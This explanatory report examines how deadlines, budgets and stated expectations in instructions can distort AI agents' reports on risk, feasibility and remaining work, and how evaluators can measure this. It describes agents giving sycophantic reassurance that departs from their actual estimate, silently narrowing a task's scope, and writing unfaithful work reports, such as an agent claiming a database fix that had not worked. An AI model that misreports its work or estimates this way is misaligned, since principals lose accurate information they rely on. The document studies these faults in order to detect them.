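# How deadlines, budgets and expectations in instructions affect what AI agents report about risk, feasibility and remaining work

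## What can a deadline, a budget or an expectation do to an agent's report?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a file editor and a command line, and then reports on the result. People who assign these tasks often mention a deadline, a budget or the result they expect. Suppose that at 1 pm a company asks a coding agent to migrate its customer database to a new server "by 5 pm". The company wants to know how risky the job is, whether the agent can finish in time and, later in the afternoon, how much work remains. Moving the deadline to midnight wouldn't change the number of tables in the database, but it might change the agent's answers, and some reasons for such a change are better than others.

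The company is the agent's principal, the person or organisation whose instructions the agent works under. *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the developer Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, lists three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and the users of those products. A principal can also be an AI. When one instance of Claude divides a job among subagents, it acts as their operator or user, so an agent's deadline can come from another agent.

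The harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and limits. Some limits therefore come from the harness rather than the request. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, would wrap up tasks too early as it neared its context limit, the most text it could take in at once. Anthropic's engineers changed the harness to reset the context.

A deadline or budget in an agent's instructions is a stated limit. The model reads it as text, so it may affect the text that the model writes. A budget may count money, steps or tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Anthropic's *Task budgets*, part of the documentation for its current models, describes a token budget set by the developer. The model sees a running countdown and uses it to pace the work and finish gracefully, for instance by summarising its findings before the tokens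 run out. This budget is advisory, and the model may overrun it when stopping in the middle of an action would do more damage than finishing. An enforced cap needs no cooperation from the model. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) describes one in which the platform adds up what a session costs and pauses the session at the cap.

A stated expectation is a hope or belief that the principal expresses about the result, such as "this should be low risk". It doesn't restrict the agent, but like a deadline or a budget, it is part of the model's input.

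### Risk, feasibility and remaining work

The company in the example has asked for three kinds of report. A risk report covers what could go wrong, such as lost rows, an hour of downtime or a billing system that can no longer look up customer records, and how likely and how bad each problem would be. A feasibility report covers whether the agent can do the job to the required standard within the limit. A report of remaining work covers what is left and, by implication, what the agent has already done.

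Reports about risk, feasibility and remaining work differ in what they can be checked against. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) separates three records that a coding agent leaves: its stated plan, the log of its tool calls, and its final account to the user. The agent writes the plan and the account, while the harness logs each call as it happens. If the agent reports that it has copied 40 of 60 tables, a reader can check the log to see whether that is true. A report is unfaithful if it contains a claim about the agent's own work that the records contradict or fail to support.

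There is no such log to check a risk figure against. If the agent puts the chance of data loss at 2 percent and the migration then loses data, the figure may still have been right. Only a long series of such figures can show whether the agent is calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 2 percent chance happen about 2 percent of the time. So a forecast can be badly off without being unfaithful, and an agent can describe its finished work accurately while being far too optimistic about the work that remains.

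### Estimate, plan and commitment

Software managers struggled to get honest numbers under deadlines long before they had agents. In *Demystifying the Black Art of Software Estimation*, McConnell defines an estimate as a prediction of a project's length or cost. A target is a desirable business objective, such as having a version ready for a trade show in May. A commitment is a promise to deliver particular features by a given date and to an agreed standard. McConnell observes that executives who ask for an estimate are often asking for a commitment, or for a plan to meet a target, and that a target can be mandatory without being achievable.

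*Buying time in software development* (Matsubara, Steinmacher and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar separation that the researcher Magne Jørgensen recommends. A "PX estimate" is the amount of effort that the estimator believes has an X percent chance of being enough. Planned effort is the figure in the project plan. "Effort-to-win" is the figure that the client or the market will accept. All three may be quoted in hours, which makes them easy to confuse.

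Suppose the agent believes it has an even chance of finishing the full database migration within six hours and a 90 percent chance of finishing within nine. Those two numbers, the P50 and the P90, are its estimate. Its plan is what it schedules, perhaps the customer and order tables this afternoon and the audit history tomorrow morning. Its commitment is what it promises, which might be the customer and order tables by 5 pm today and everything else by noon tomorrow.

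The deadline should shape the schedule, since some tasks fit in four hours and others don't. It should also shape the promise, which has to account for what the other side needs and the consequences of failure. A column in Communications of the ACM recommends that a commitment equal the cost of the project plus the cost of its risk, which is usually noticeably above the most likely figure. But the deadline should not change T. If the job and the method stay the same, moving the deadline from 5 pm to 8 pm gives the agent three more hours without reducing the work.

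Feasibility does depend on the deadline. The chance of finishing in time is P(T ≤ d), where d is the number of hours available. With four hours it is below 50 percent, because the P50 is six, and with seven hours it is between 50 and 90 percent. The estimate of T is the same in both cases. Risk depends on the deadline only through the plan. An agent that drops the rehearsal of a rollback (a return to the old database) to finish by 5 pm has made the job more dangerous, so it should report a higher risk than it would with a later deadline that left time for the rehearsal.

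The word "estimate" can refer to several quantities. In *Time Predictions*, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018) note that the terminology is far from standard and distinguish the amount of work a task requires from the number of days it takes and the point at which it ends. O'Reilly's *Appendix C. Software Estimation Tips* includes the questions of whether a single figure is really a target and how probable it is. Both questions apply to an agent's estimate of "about four hours".

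### Four routes from a stated limit to a changed report

A time limit may be evidence about the size of the job. An agent that treats it that way might write, "You have set aside four hours, so the schema is probably simpler than I assumed, and I now expect the work to take about that long." This reasoning is sound, and the estimate should change, if the person who chose 5 pm ran the last migration, but the inference is worthless if 5 pm is when the support staff go home. *More time, more work* (Goswami and Urminsky, 2020) makes the same distinction for people who predict how long others will take. An informed manager's time limit can be a valid signal of the work involved, but a limit may also come from a client's needs or from a negotiation among several parties, and intuition is a poor guide to which.

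Goswami and Urminsky also propose that this inference can go wrong because people learn that big tasks tend to have long deadlines. They may then picture a bigger task whenever the deadline is longer, even if they know that someone chose it by tossing a coin. Zhu, Bagchi and Hock similarly argue in *Mere Deadline Effect* (2019) that a longer deadline makes a goal seem harder. Both works are about people, but a language model could have learned the same association from what people write.

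The limit may instead lead the agent to report on a smaller job than the one it was given. It might write, "I can finish the migration by 5 pm, and the risk is low." That may be true if "the migration" has come to mean the live tables, without the audit history or the rollback rehearsal. Cutting the job down is often the right response to a limit. It is also the purpose of a token budget, since Anthropic describes task budgets as a control on how much total work the model does. Matsubara and colleagues describe human developers who estimate only a minimal version of an urgent task and finish the rest in time they have added to the estimates for other tasks. The report becomes misleading when the reader still has the full job in mind. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid helping with a watered-down version of a task without telling the user why.

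Anchoring is the pull of an estimate towards a number the estimator has already seen, even an uninformative one, and it requires no inference. The agent whose even-odds figure would have been six hours might write, "The migration should take about four and a half hours." In the standard account, which Goswami and Urminsky contrast with their own, information that fits the anchor comes to mind more easily and the estimator adjusts too little away from the anchor, so estimates bunch around it. A stray "4 hours" in an unrelated ticket could have the same effect as the deadline. A reader couldn't detect this from the report, because the agent need not mention the number or have any argument for staying close to it.

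Finally, the limit may show the agent what answer would please the principal. The agent might write: "This is a routine migration and we are on track for 5 pm." A model's tendency to say what it thinks its user wants to hear is usually called sycophancy. The agent's actual estimate may not have changed. It could estimate six hours when asked in a neutral setting and still tell a hurried principal that all is well. A stated expectation encourages sycophancy more directly than a deadline does, because "this should be low risk" gives the agent the wording of the welcome answer. The expectation can also be evidence about the risk if the principal knows the system well.

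People at work will recognise this pattern. The essay *Learn to Estimate*, from the collection *97 Things Every Programmer Should Know*, describes a programmer who estimates one month for a feature when the manager has only one week. The programmer asks for at least three weeks, the manager offers two, and they settle on two, which then counts as the programmer's own estimate. At a Brazilian company that Matsubara and colleagues observed, a team leader added up the figures for a task, got nine days, and doubted that nine days could be defended. Although nobody had learned anything new about the software, a colleague then cut each of two rounds of testing from two days to a day and a half, which gave the leader a total of eight days that could be defended.

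Anthropic asks Claude to be honest even when the answer is unwelcome, and to express no more or less confidence than it actually has. It also rules out misleading by selective emphasis. This matters for risk reports, because an agent can describe five minor risks at length and mention the serious one only briefly.

The routes can also combine. An agent could arrive at "about four hours, low risk" by any of them, so a reader who sees only that estimate cannot tell whether the agent learned something from the deadline or just changed its estimate to fit.

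### Who relies on the reports

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe an ordinary situation in which a developer gives a coding agent a task, steps away, and comes back to a message about what the agent did. Earlier research on trust in automation assumed that operators learn about a machine from displays and logs that somebody designed, but a language-model agent writes the account of its own work.

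Developers, later agent sessions and automated evaluators all read an agent's reports. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent resuming a job in a fresh session depends on records of what earlier sessions did, so a false claim in those records becomes a false premise for everything after it. If an automated evaluator gives credit for success that the agent merely asserts, training on that feedback may strengthen the habit of making unsupported claims.

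Yang and colleagues give an example close to the migration case. A user asked an agent to repair a database that kept producing missing-table errors. The agent added calls to the code and reported that these ensured the tables would exist when other parts of the program looked for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. After the user objected, the agent found that its routine had been discarding every block of database commands because each block began with a comment. Their account mentions no deadline, but one could add to the harm, since a user in a hurry has less time to restart the server and check.

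A report biased towards the limit causes different problems depending on what it covers. If the agent understates the risk at 1 pm, the company may skip the backup it would otherwise have made. If the agent overstates feasibility, the company tells customers that the service will be back at five. If at 4:30 the agent understates the remaining work, the person who could have stayed late goes home. People use time estimates to decide how to prepare, sometimes with terrible results. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen recall that Napoleon expected to defeat Russia in 20 to 30 days, brought food for about 30, and returned after five months.

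An estimate that shifts towards a limit can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. An agent given until Friday might report that a task needs three days when it needs only six hours, and the company would then delay other projects unnecessarily.

A deadline that lowers an estimate can also defeat the estimate's purpose. *Learn to Estimate* quotes McConnell's view that the primary purpose of estimating software work is to determine whether a project's targets are realistic, rather than to predict the outcome. An agent that answers "probably six hours, possibly nine" at 1 pm gives the company time to move the deadline, postpone the audit history or bring in a second engineer. If the agent lowers its estimate to four hours because of the deadline, the estimate will match the deadline however unrealistic it is, and the company won't learn until 5 pm that the work needs more time.

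## How can distortion be told from a reasonable update?

An evaluator can detect a deadline's influence by giving an agent the same job several times, changing only the deadline, and comparing the reports. Many tests of bias use similar paired prompts. *CogBias* (2026), a set of tests for cognitive biases in language models, pairs every question containing a trigger, such as an irrelevant number, with a control version without the trigger.

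Suppose an agent has to move all of a company's databases to new servers. Before it learns of any deadline, it expects the work to take 40 hours, and its uncertainty follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8 hours. This means it sees about a two-in-three chance that the job will take between 32 and 48 hours. An evaluator then asks for a report in each of two fresh sessions, one with a 30-hour deadline and one with a 50-hour deadline. In both sessions, the evaluator fixes the scope of the job and tells the agent that a coin toss decided the deadline.

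The coin toss provides no information about the databases, so the estimate of remaining work, which at this point is the whole job, should be 40 hours under either deadline. The probability of finishing in time should be about 11 percent for the 30-hour deadline, which is 1.25 standard deviations below the mean, and about 89 percent for the 50-hour deadline, which is the same distance above it. The table compares these reports with those of an agent whose estimate moves halfway towards each deadline while its standard deviation stays at 8 hours.

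| Report | 30-hour deadline | 50-hour deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate, unaffected by the deadline | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| Chance of finishing in time | 11% | 89% |
| Estimate, pulled halfway to the deadline | 35 hours | 45 hours |
| Chance of finishing in time | 27% | 73% |

The pull more than doubles the reported chance of meeting the tight deadline, and it makes the generous deadline look riskier than it is. An evaluator who asked only about feasibility could easily miss this, because the reported chance still rises with the deadline, as it should, but by less than 50 percentage points instead of almost 80. The evaluator therefore has to ask for the estimate separately.

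The comparison also depends on the scope staying fixed. A tight deadline can lead an agent to report on a smaller job, so the evaluator should ask it to list what its estimate covers.

A deadline can also change how fast someone works. Goswami and Urminsky ruled this out in an experiment where people estimated how long a worker would need for a jigsaw puzzle. The participants knew that a coin flip had set the time limit and that the worker didn't know about it, yet a longer limit still raised their estimates. An agent estimating its own work knows its deadline, but an evaluator could ask it to estimate the work of another agent that doesn't know the deadline.

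### The anchoring index

The anchoring index expresses the shift in the estimates as a fraction of the distance between the numbers that caused it:

anchoring index = (estimate after high anchor − estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the migration, the index is (45 − 35) / (50 − 30) = 0.5. An index of 0 means the estimates did not change with the anchors, and 1 means they moved as far as the anchors did. *Impact of Request Formats on Effort Estimation* (Çalıklı and Alhamed, 2025) illustrates the formula with an older experiment on software estimates, in which anchors of 2 and 20 months produced mean estimates of 5.1 and 15.4 months, an index of 0.57.

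The measure comes from *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (Jacowitz and Kahneman, 1995). Jacowitz and Kahneman collected estimates from a calibration group that saw no anchor, then set the anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates. This keeps the anchors plausible and lets researchers pool results from different questions. If an agent's estimates without a deadline averaged 40 hours over many runs, with a standard deviation of 8, the anchors would be about 32 and 48 hours.

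An evaluator can ask a language model the same question as many times as they like. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) takes the median of 100 answers for each anchor and counts an index above 0.4 as obvious anchoring if the two groups of answers also differ significantly. Its version of the index uses the absolute value, so it doesn't show the direction of the shift. Direction matters for deadlines because an agent that raises its estimate when given a tight deadline has a different fault from one that lowers it.

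The index also doesn't show whether the two deadlines affect the estimate equally. If the 30-hour deadline lowers the estimate from 40 to 35 and the 50-hour deadline leaves it at 40, the index is 0.25. Only a third version of the prompt, without a deadline, would show that the whole effect comes from the 30-hour deadline.

Differences in hours are a poor measure when plausible answers vary by large factors. Suppose anchors of 4 and 400 hours move the 40-hour estimate to 20 and 80. The estimate has halved in one case and doubled in the other, but the index is only 60/396, or 0.15, because the 400-hour anchor accounts for nearly all of the denominator. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, uses natural logarithms instead:

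log anchoring index = [ln(high estimate) − ln(low estimate)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

The log version compares ratios, so the same answers give ln 4 / ln 100, or 0.30. The choice of version hardly matters for deadlines as close together as 30 and 50 hours, where the pulled agent's log index is 0.49.

Neither version accounts for where the number came from, so Jhang presented the same numbers both as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and as the figure of a "reliable reference source". Source selectivity is the index for the reliable source minus the index for the random number. For example, an agent that moves halfway towards an experienced engineer's figure has a selectivity of 0.5 if it ignores a random number, and 0 if it also moves halfway towards the random number.

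An agent that ignores both numbers also gets a selectivity score of 0, and it may be right to ignore them. The "reliable" figures in Jhang's test were wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a model that knew the true value had good reason to disregard them. Selectivity measures how a model responds to a source's description, not its accuracy, and can be interpreted only alongside the two indices used to calculate it.

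An agent can have a low index simply because it is stubborn. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) added suggested answers to factual multiple-choice questions. For half of the questions, the model's first answer had been wrong and the suggestion was correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a more credible source, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for Sonnet 5. These questions involved no deadlines, but an agent that held to an estimate of 40 hours whoever set the deadline would look independent in a test that used only coin tosses.

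### How much weight does a deadline deserve?

Suppose now that an informed principal chose the 30 hours. The deadline is then a noisy signal of how long the work takes. Let s be its standard deviation, meaning how widely this principal's deadlines scatter around the true durations, and assume that the principal's errors are independent of the agent's. The standard rule for combining two such figures, which Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, use as a benchmark for language models, weights each by the inverse of its variance. The agent's variance is 8², or 64, so the proper weight of the deadline is

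w = (1/s²) / (1/s² + 1/64) = 64 / (64 + s²)

and the new estimate is 40 − 10w hours. If s is 24, the weight is one tenth and the estimate falls to 39. If s is 8, the weight is one half and the estimate falls to 35. A halfway shift is therefore right only if the principal knows as much about the job as the agent does. For a coin toss, s is in effect infinite and the weight is zero.

Even with a principal that well informed, the agent should report about 19 percent, not 27. A second source of information reduces uncertainty as well as moving the mean. The new variance is (1 − w) × 64, which is 32 when the weight is one half. That gives a standard deviation of about 5.7 hours and a chance of about 19 percent of finishing within 30 hours. An agent that reports 27 percent has moved its mean as though it had learned something, but has not reduced its uncertainty. An evaluator can catch this by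 asking for a range as well as a single figure.

The rule also assumes that the principal's deadlines are right on average. A principal that always asks for ten hours less than it expects the work to take would write "30 hours" for a 40-hour job, and an agent that knew this habit should keep its estimate at 40. The assumption of independence fails if the principal took its figure from the agent's own earlier report, because repeating that figure adds no information.

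Researchers who study advice use a related measure for a single revision, called the weight of advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) defines this weight, w, as the revised estimate minus the first estimate, divided by the advice minus the first estimate. If an estimate moves from 40 to 35 hours after a 30-hour deadline, w is −5/−10, or 0.5. The ratio w/(1 − w) gives the precision that the estimator implicitly assigns to the source, relative to its own. Here the ratio is 1, which corresponds to an s of 8. The measure becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. With a 39-hour deadline, a chance drift from 40 to 41 hours would give a weight of −1.

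*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* finds that people move 39 percent of the way towards advice on average, and treats 50 percent as the rational figure. Fifty percent is correct only if the adviser and the recipient are equally well informed. In the migration example, 39 percent would be the correct weight for a principal with an s of about 10 hours.

The proper weight also depends on how much the agent knows. If the agent's own standard deviation were 24 hours instead of 8, it should give a principal with an s of 24 a weight of one half rather than one tenth, and the less the agent knows, the closer the proper weight gets to one. This makes high anchoring indices harder to interpret. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found no anchoring in a model's answers about real quantities and almost total anchoring in its answers about invented ones,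 but notes that the model may have been rationally using the only signal it had about the invented ones. For the same reason, Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that identical evidence could help a weak model and harm a strong one. An evaluator therefore needs the agent's estimate and its uncertainty from before it saw the deadline.

Asking the agent whether the deadline is informative is not enough to tell distortion from a reasonable update. In some of Kawada and Kellis's tests, models that correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to check it went on to adopt it in 93 to 100 percent of cases.

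In practice, s may be unknown. One solution is to build a task in which the amount of information is known. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) compares language models with an ideal observer that has already seen 64 observations and then receives 16 more. The new observations are real evidence and should have a weight of 0.20 in the revised estimate, but the models gave them a weight of 0.32 to 0.38.

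Another solution is to test only the direction of the change. Ma and colleagues make one source of information noisier and check whether the model gives it less weight, because the right size of the change differs from model to model. Shapira and colleagues vary a source's stated record of correct answers and find that models follow the source more often as the record improves. An evaluator could do the same with deadlines by telling the agent either that this principal's earlier deadlines were usually within three hours of the actual time or that they were usually wrong by 20 hours.

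### Stated expectations

A remark such as "this should be low risk" contains no number, so an anchoring index can't be calculated for it. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's probabilities under three conditions: no opinion in the prompt, an opinion from an unnamed third party, and the same opinion from the user. The shift from the first condition to the second may be a response to evidence. *BASIL* measures sycophancy as any further shift in the third. This assumes that the user and the third party are equally well informed, which is doubtful when the user runs the system and the third party is a stranger.

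Atwell and colleagues also check whether a model's revision is consistent with its own beliefs. They ask separately for the probability of an outcome, the probability of the evidence if the outcome occurs and if it doesn't, and the revised probability, and then apply Bayes' rule. The same check works for deadlines. The agent's move from 11 to 27 percent is consistent only if it believes that principals set a 30-hour deadline about three times as often for jobs that fit into 30 hours as for jobs that don't. If it rates the deadline as equally likely in both cases, its reported chance should not have changed.

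An evaluator can also vary who will read the answer. Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see their answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claims moved the answers by similar amounts in both conditions, which suggests that the shift came more from giving the claims too much weight as evidence than from trying to please a reader.

### Influence and error

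A distorted estimate can still be more accurate than an undistorted one. Suppose a coin toss sets the deadline for a migration that turns out to take 34 hours. An agent that lowered its estimate from 40 hours to 35 because of the deadline was closer than an agent that stayed at 40. But the first agent was lucky, since it would have said 45 under the other deadline. Atwell and colleagues describe the same kind of luck in models that respond too weakly to evidence, where a sycophantic shift can bring the answer closer to the correct one for the wrong reason.

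The paired test shows that the deadline influenced the estimate and that the answers are inconsistent, since 35 and 45 hours can't both be the best estimate for the same job. It can't show which figure is further from the truth. One completed migration would barely help, because an actual time of 34 hours is within one standard deviation (8 hours) of both 35 and 40. With 16 comparable jobs, the standard error of the average would be 8/√16, or 2 hours, and a five-hour bias would begin to stand out.

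Goswami and Urminsky could compare predictions with actual times in one of their experiments. Workers solved a puzzle in 2.2 minutes on average under a 5-minute limit and in 2.8 minutes under a 15-minute limit, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Other participants predicted 3.5 and 6.9 minutes, overestimating in both cases and by more under the longer limit.

A reasonable estimate can also turn out to be wrong. Shapira and colleagues judge an update by the support available when the model made it, since good evidence sometimes points to a false answer. If an agent moves its estimate to 35 hours because a well-informed principal chose 30, the update is reasonable even if the job then takes 45.

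### Changes from neutral rewording

Any edit to a prompt may change a model's answer, even one that should make no difference. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 gave a different answer 14.9 percent of the time. Merely rewording a sentence changed 14.1 percent of the answers, so the 14.9 percent figure alone is not good evidence of a gender effect.

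An evaluator who adds a deadline to a prompt therefore needs a second set of prompts with neutral edits. If rewording typically moves the 40-hour estimate by six hours, a five-hour shift in a single pair of reports is not evidence that the deadline had an effect. The neutral edits should also be about as large as the edit under test. When Yang, Levy and colleagues had a model reword 5 percent of a prompt's tokens, 6 percent of the answers to one question changed. When it reworded 60 percent, 14 percent changed. They also tried adding an irrelevant sentence, "A family member came with me to the appointment."

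Repeating the unchanged prompt is not enough, because it measures how much a model's answers vary by chance but not how they respond to new wording. In the same study, 14 of 24 comparisons showed effects larger than chance variation, but 12 of those 14 effects disappeared when the researchers compared them with neutral rewording.

Even an irrelevant sentence added to the instructions can affect an AI agent's behavior. In tests of an AI shopper, *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measured an effect of 2.0 to 4.5 percent for a neutral sentence, depending on the wording of the other instructions. Weak claims that a product was popular had a smaller effect, less than 1 percent.

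The direction of the changes helps separate a small real effect from this noise. Neutral rewording should raise some estimates and lower others, whereas a pull towards the deadline lowers them when the deadline is 30 hours and raises them when it is 50. Yang, Levy and colleagues used this kind of analysis on professional biographies and found that changing a man's biography to a woman's made two models favour "nurse" over "professor" slightly more. Few of the final answers changed, so counting only those changes would have made the effect look negligible. A yes-or-no question about the migration would have the same weakness, since an agent could answer "no" whether its estimate was 11 or 27 percent.

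The deadline may have had an effect even if the shift is no larger than the baseline. Some supposedly neutral rewordings change the meaning a little, which raises the baseline and can hide a real effect, especially in a small test.

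## What do deadlines and expectations do to people's estimates and risk reports?

Software developers often estimate jobs for customers who have already named a figure. Since the early 2000s, researchers have varied that figure and recorded how the estimates change. Most experiments vary an expectation about the amount of work rather than a deadline. Usually nobody builds the software afterwards, so the experiments more often show that the expectation influenced the estimates than that the estimates were wrong.

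*The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimation* (Jørgensen, 2008) describes the best-known experiment on how expectations affect estimates, which Jørgensen and Sjøberg ran with software professionals. Three groups estimated the same system from the same specification. One group read that the customer thought 1,000 work-hours reasonable, another read 50, and a control group read nothing about the customer's view. The first two groups were also told that the customer knew very little about the work involved, and were instructed not to let the expectation affect them and to give a realistic estimate for a system of sufficient quality.

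The mean estimate was 555 hours when the customer expected 1,000, 99 when the customer expected 50, and 456 when no expectation was given. The anchoring index is (555 − 99) / (1,000 − 50), or 0.48. The low figure had the larger effect. It moved the mean 88 percent of the way from 456 to 50, whereas the high figure moved it only 18 percent of the way from 456 to 1,000. Most of the professionals said afterwards that the customer's figure had not influenced them at all, and none thought it had influenced them much.

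The effect also appears when people spend longer on their estimates. In *Anchoring and Adjustment in Software Estimation*, Aranda (2005) gave 23 people, mostly graduate students in computer science, a ten-page specification for a system to analyse foreign trade statistics. Most spent one to two hours on the task, and they could use any method or tool. They also received a project description quoting a manager at the client, and only this quotation differed between groups. In all three versions, the manager admitted to having no experience with software projects. The manager then guessed 2 months in one version, guessed 20 months in another, and left the estimate to the participants in the control version.

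The 2-month group estimated an average of 6.8 months, the 20-month group 17.4 and the control group 8.3, which gives an index of 0.59. Çalıklı and Alhamed quote an index of 0.57 for this experiment, but that figure covers only the 16 participants who relied mainly on their own judgement instead of a formula. People who had estimated real projects before were affected almost as much, with means of 7.8 and 17.8 months.

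In this experiment, most of the effect came from the high figure. The difference between the 2-month group and the control group was small enough to be chance, in groups of nine and six people. Aranda suggests that estimators may be optimistic even when nobody prompts them, in which case a low figure would lower their estimates only slightly. That explanation doesn't fit the other experiment, where the customer's low figure of 50 hours had a huge effect. Together, the two experiments don't show that either low or high figures are safer.

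Aranda also asked how far off each estimate might be. The average answer was 26 percent either way, which was too narrow to make up for the influence of the manager's guess. The longest durations that the 2-month group allowed for averaged 8.7 months, and the shortest that the 20-month group allowed for averaged 12.8 months, so a range around an anchored estimate can be as misleading as the estimate itself.

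### Figures that nobody believes

An unrealistic number in a question can change professionals' estimates. Science Norway's *This makes us miss the mark in completion time* describes experiments by the psychologist Erik Løhre with 381 software developers. Løhre asked some of them how likely it was that a small web application for displaying information on maps would take less than 1,000 hours, about six months' work for one person. Nearly all of them thought 1,000 hours would be enough, but their own estimates still averaged 160 hours, compared with 40 hours among developers who had not seen the question. Simula, the laboratory where Løhre did the research, calls the 1,000-hour figure absurdly high in *Erik Løhre successfully defended his PhD* (2015).

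In another project, some developers first considered whether a searchable library system would take less than ten hours to build. They estimated 30 hours, while the control group estimated 60. Measured in hours, the estimates moved 60 percent of the way towards the ten-hour figure but only 12.5 percent of the way towards the 1,000-hour figure. On a logarithmic scale, the optimistic ten-hour figure and the absurd 1,000-hour figure had about as much effect as each other, at 0.39 and 0.43.

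An impossibly low figure can reduce estimates more than a low one. Software professionals gave a median estimate of 100 hours for a task when they read that the customer expected it to take 40 hours, and 60 hours when they read that the customer expected 4. Both groups had been told to disregard the customer's expectation. The median in a control group was 160 hours.

The wording of such questions may explain part of the effect. Someone who asks whether a job will take less than ten hours seems to regard ten hours as a possible answer, and a cooperative listener takes that into account, which is reasonable if the speaker knows something about the job. But this is a poor explanation in the case of the customer, because the instructions said explicitly that the customer did not know.

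*Numerical anchors and their strong effects on software development effort estimates* (Løhre and Jørgensen, 2016) found that developers with longer careers were less influenced by the anchors and estimated more accurately, although their estimates were still biased.

### Payment and practice

None of these participants earned more for accurate estimates, and none of them did the job afterwards. In *Anchoring in Project Duration Estimation* (Lorko, Servátka and Zhang, 2019), participants were paid for accuracy and did the task they had estimated. In a laboratory in Sydney, 93 people completed three rounds of judging whether inequalities between two-digit numbers were true, and estimated before each round how long it would take them to give 400 correct answers. An exact estimate earned 4.50 Australian dollars, each second of error reduced the payment by five cents, and an estimate more than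 90 seconds off earned nothing. Participants also earned more for working quickly and correctly. They had no clocks and were not told how long they had taken.

Before the first round, but not later ones, one group answered whether the task would take more or less than 3 minutes, and another group answered the same question about 20 minutes. The table shows their mean estimates beside those of people given the customer's expectation or the manager's guess.

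| Figures shown | After the low figure | With no figure | After the high figure | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer expects 50 or 1,000 hours | 99 hours | 456 hours | 555 hours | 0.48 |
| Manager guesses 2 or 20 months | 6.8 months | 8.3 months | 17.4 months | 0.59 |
| Question about 3 or 20 minutes, first round | 6.6 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 14.5 minutes | 0.47 |
| Same participants, third round | 8.7 minutes | 10.1 minutes | 12.9 minutes | 0.25 |

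Paying people for accuracy did not prevent the effect, and two rounds of practice removed only about half of it. By the third round the low group's estimates no longer differed significantly from the control group's, but the high group's still did. Actual durations didn't differ significantly between the groups in any round, so the figures had changed people's predictions but not how fast they worked. The anchored predictions were therefore wrong as well as inconsistent, and in the first round the low group underestimated its own time by 45 percent on average.

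After the third round, Lorko and colleagues asked participants how long that round had taken. The low group reported 8.2 minutes on average and the high group 13.2, though their actual times were 10.1 and 10.9 minutes. Participants earned nothing for an accurate answer, and the analysis leaves out ten answers of 30 seconds or less, which were probably slips. Still, a question asked before the first round had shifted people's reports of how long they had just worked. An AI agent can avoid this error by checking its log, if the log records times.

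An estimator's own earlier figure may act as an anchor too. People in the control group who started with low estimates kept giving low ones, and Lorko and colleagues call this self-anchoring. This is weak evidence, because habitual optimists would show the same pattern without an anchor. In a more convincing, randomised test, software professionals gave a median estimate of 195 hours for a medium-sized task if they had just estimated a large one, and 95 hours if they had just estimated a small one.

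Lorko and colleagues found that past durations predicted task times better than people's judgement did. They used the average time taken in each round as the prediction for everyone in the next. This prediction was more accurate than the participants' own estimates 69 percent of the time. In the third round, its average error was 128 seconds, compared with 227 seconds for the participants' estimates.

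### Asking how much fits into the time

A question can also introduce a deadline, as when a manager asks how much of a job the team can finish by Friday instead of how long the job will take. Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik, in *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation*, compared these two kinds of question with 54 employees of a web-development company. Half estimated the hours a small system would need. The others said how many of its requirements the company could deliver in a first week of about 30 work-hours, then estimated the hours for the rest.

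If the wording made no difference, the 30 hours plus the estimate for the remaining work should equal the other group's total. The medians were 85 hours for the people asked about the first week and 220 for the people asked about the whole job. The first group assumed about 10 hours per requirement in the first week and about 13 afterwards, while the other group's totals worked out to 28 per requirement. The first group's optimism about the first week seems to have carried over into their estimates for the rest of the work.

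Nobody built the system, but 85 hours may have been too low. When 46 outsourcing companies estimated almost the same specification in their usual way, their median was 190 hours. A repeat with other software professionals gave medians of 120 and 200 hours. The difference was in the same direction but could easily be chance. Çalıklı and Alhamed have since repeated the comparison with language models.

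Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik tested whether the length of the period people consider affects their estimates by asking students how fast a friend could copy 24 pages of a book by hand. Students who first considered how much the friend could copy in half an hour gave a median estimate of 270 minutes for all 24 pages, while those who first considered two hours gave 420. The first group expected the friend to copy four pages in half an hour, but the second expected only eight in two hours.

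In a similar test with a 42-page textbook chapter, students who first considered five hours gave about the same total estimates as students who only estimated the time for the chapter. The main danger therefore seems to be asking about a short period. Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik recommend asking how much effort a task will take or, preferably, how much similar tasks have taken.

### Professional estimates for real fees

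Because participants in a seminar have little time and nothing at stake, Jørgensen and Grimstad hired 46 outsourcing companies to estimate five projects as ordinary paid work for *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates*. According to Jørgensen, the fee averaged about 1,500 US dollars, and the companies spent between 40 and 200 hours on the estimates. The companies knew they would not be invited to build the systems, so they had no reason to quote a low figure to win the job. They were unaware that they were in an experiment, and the researchers chose at random which of them received an altered specification.

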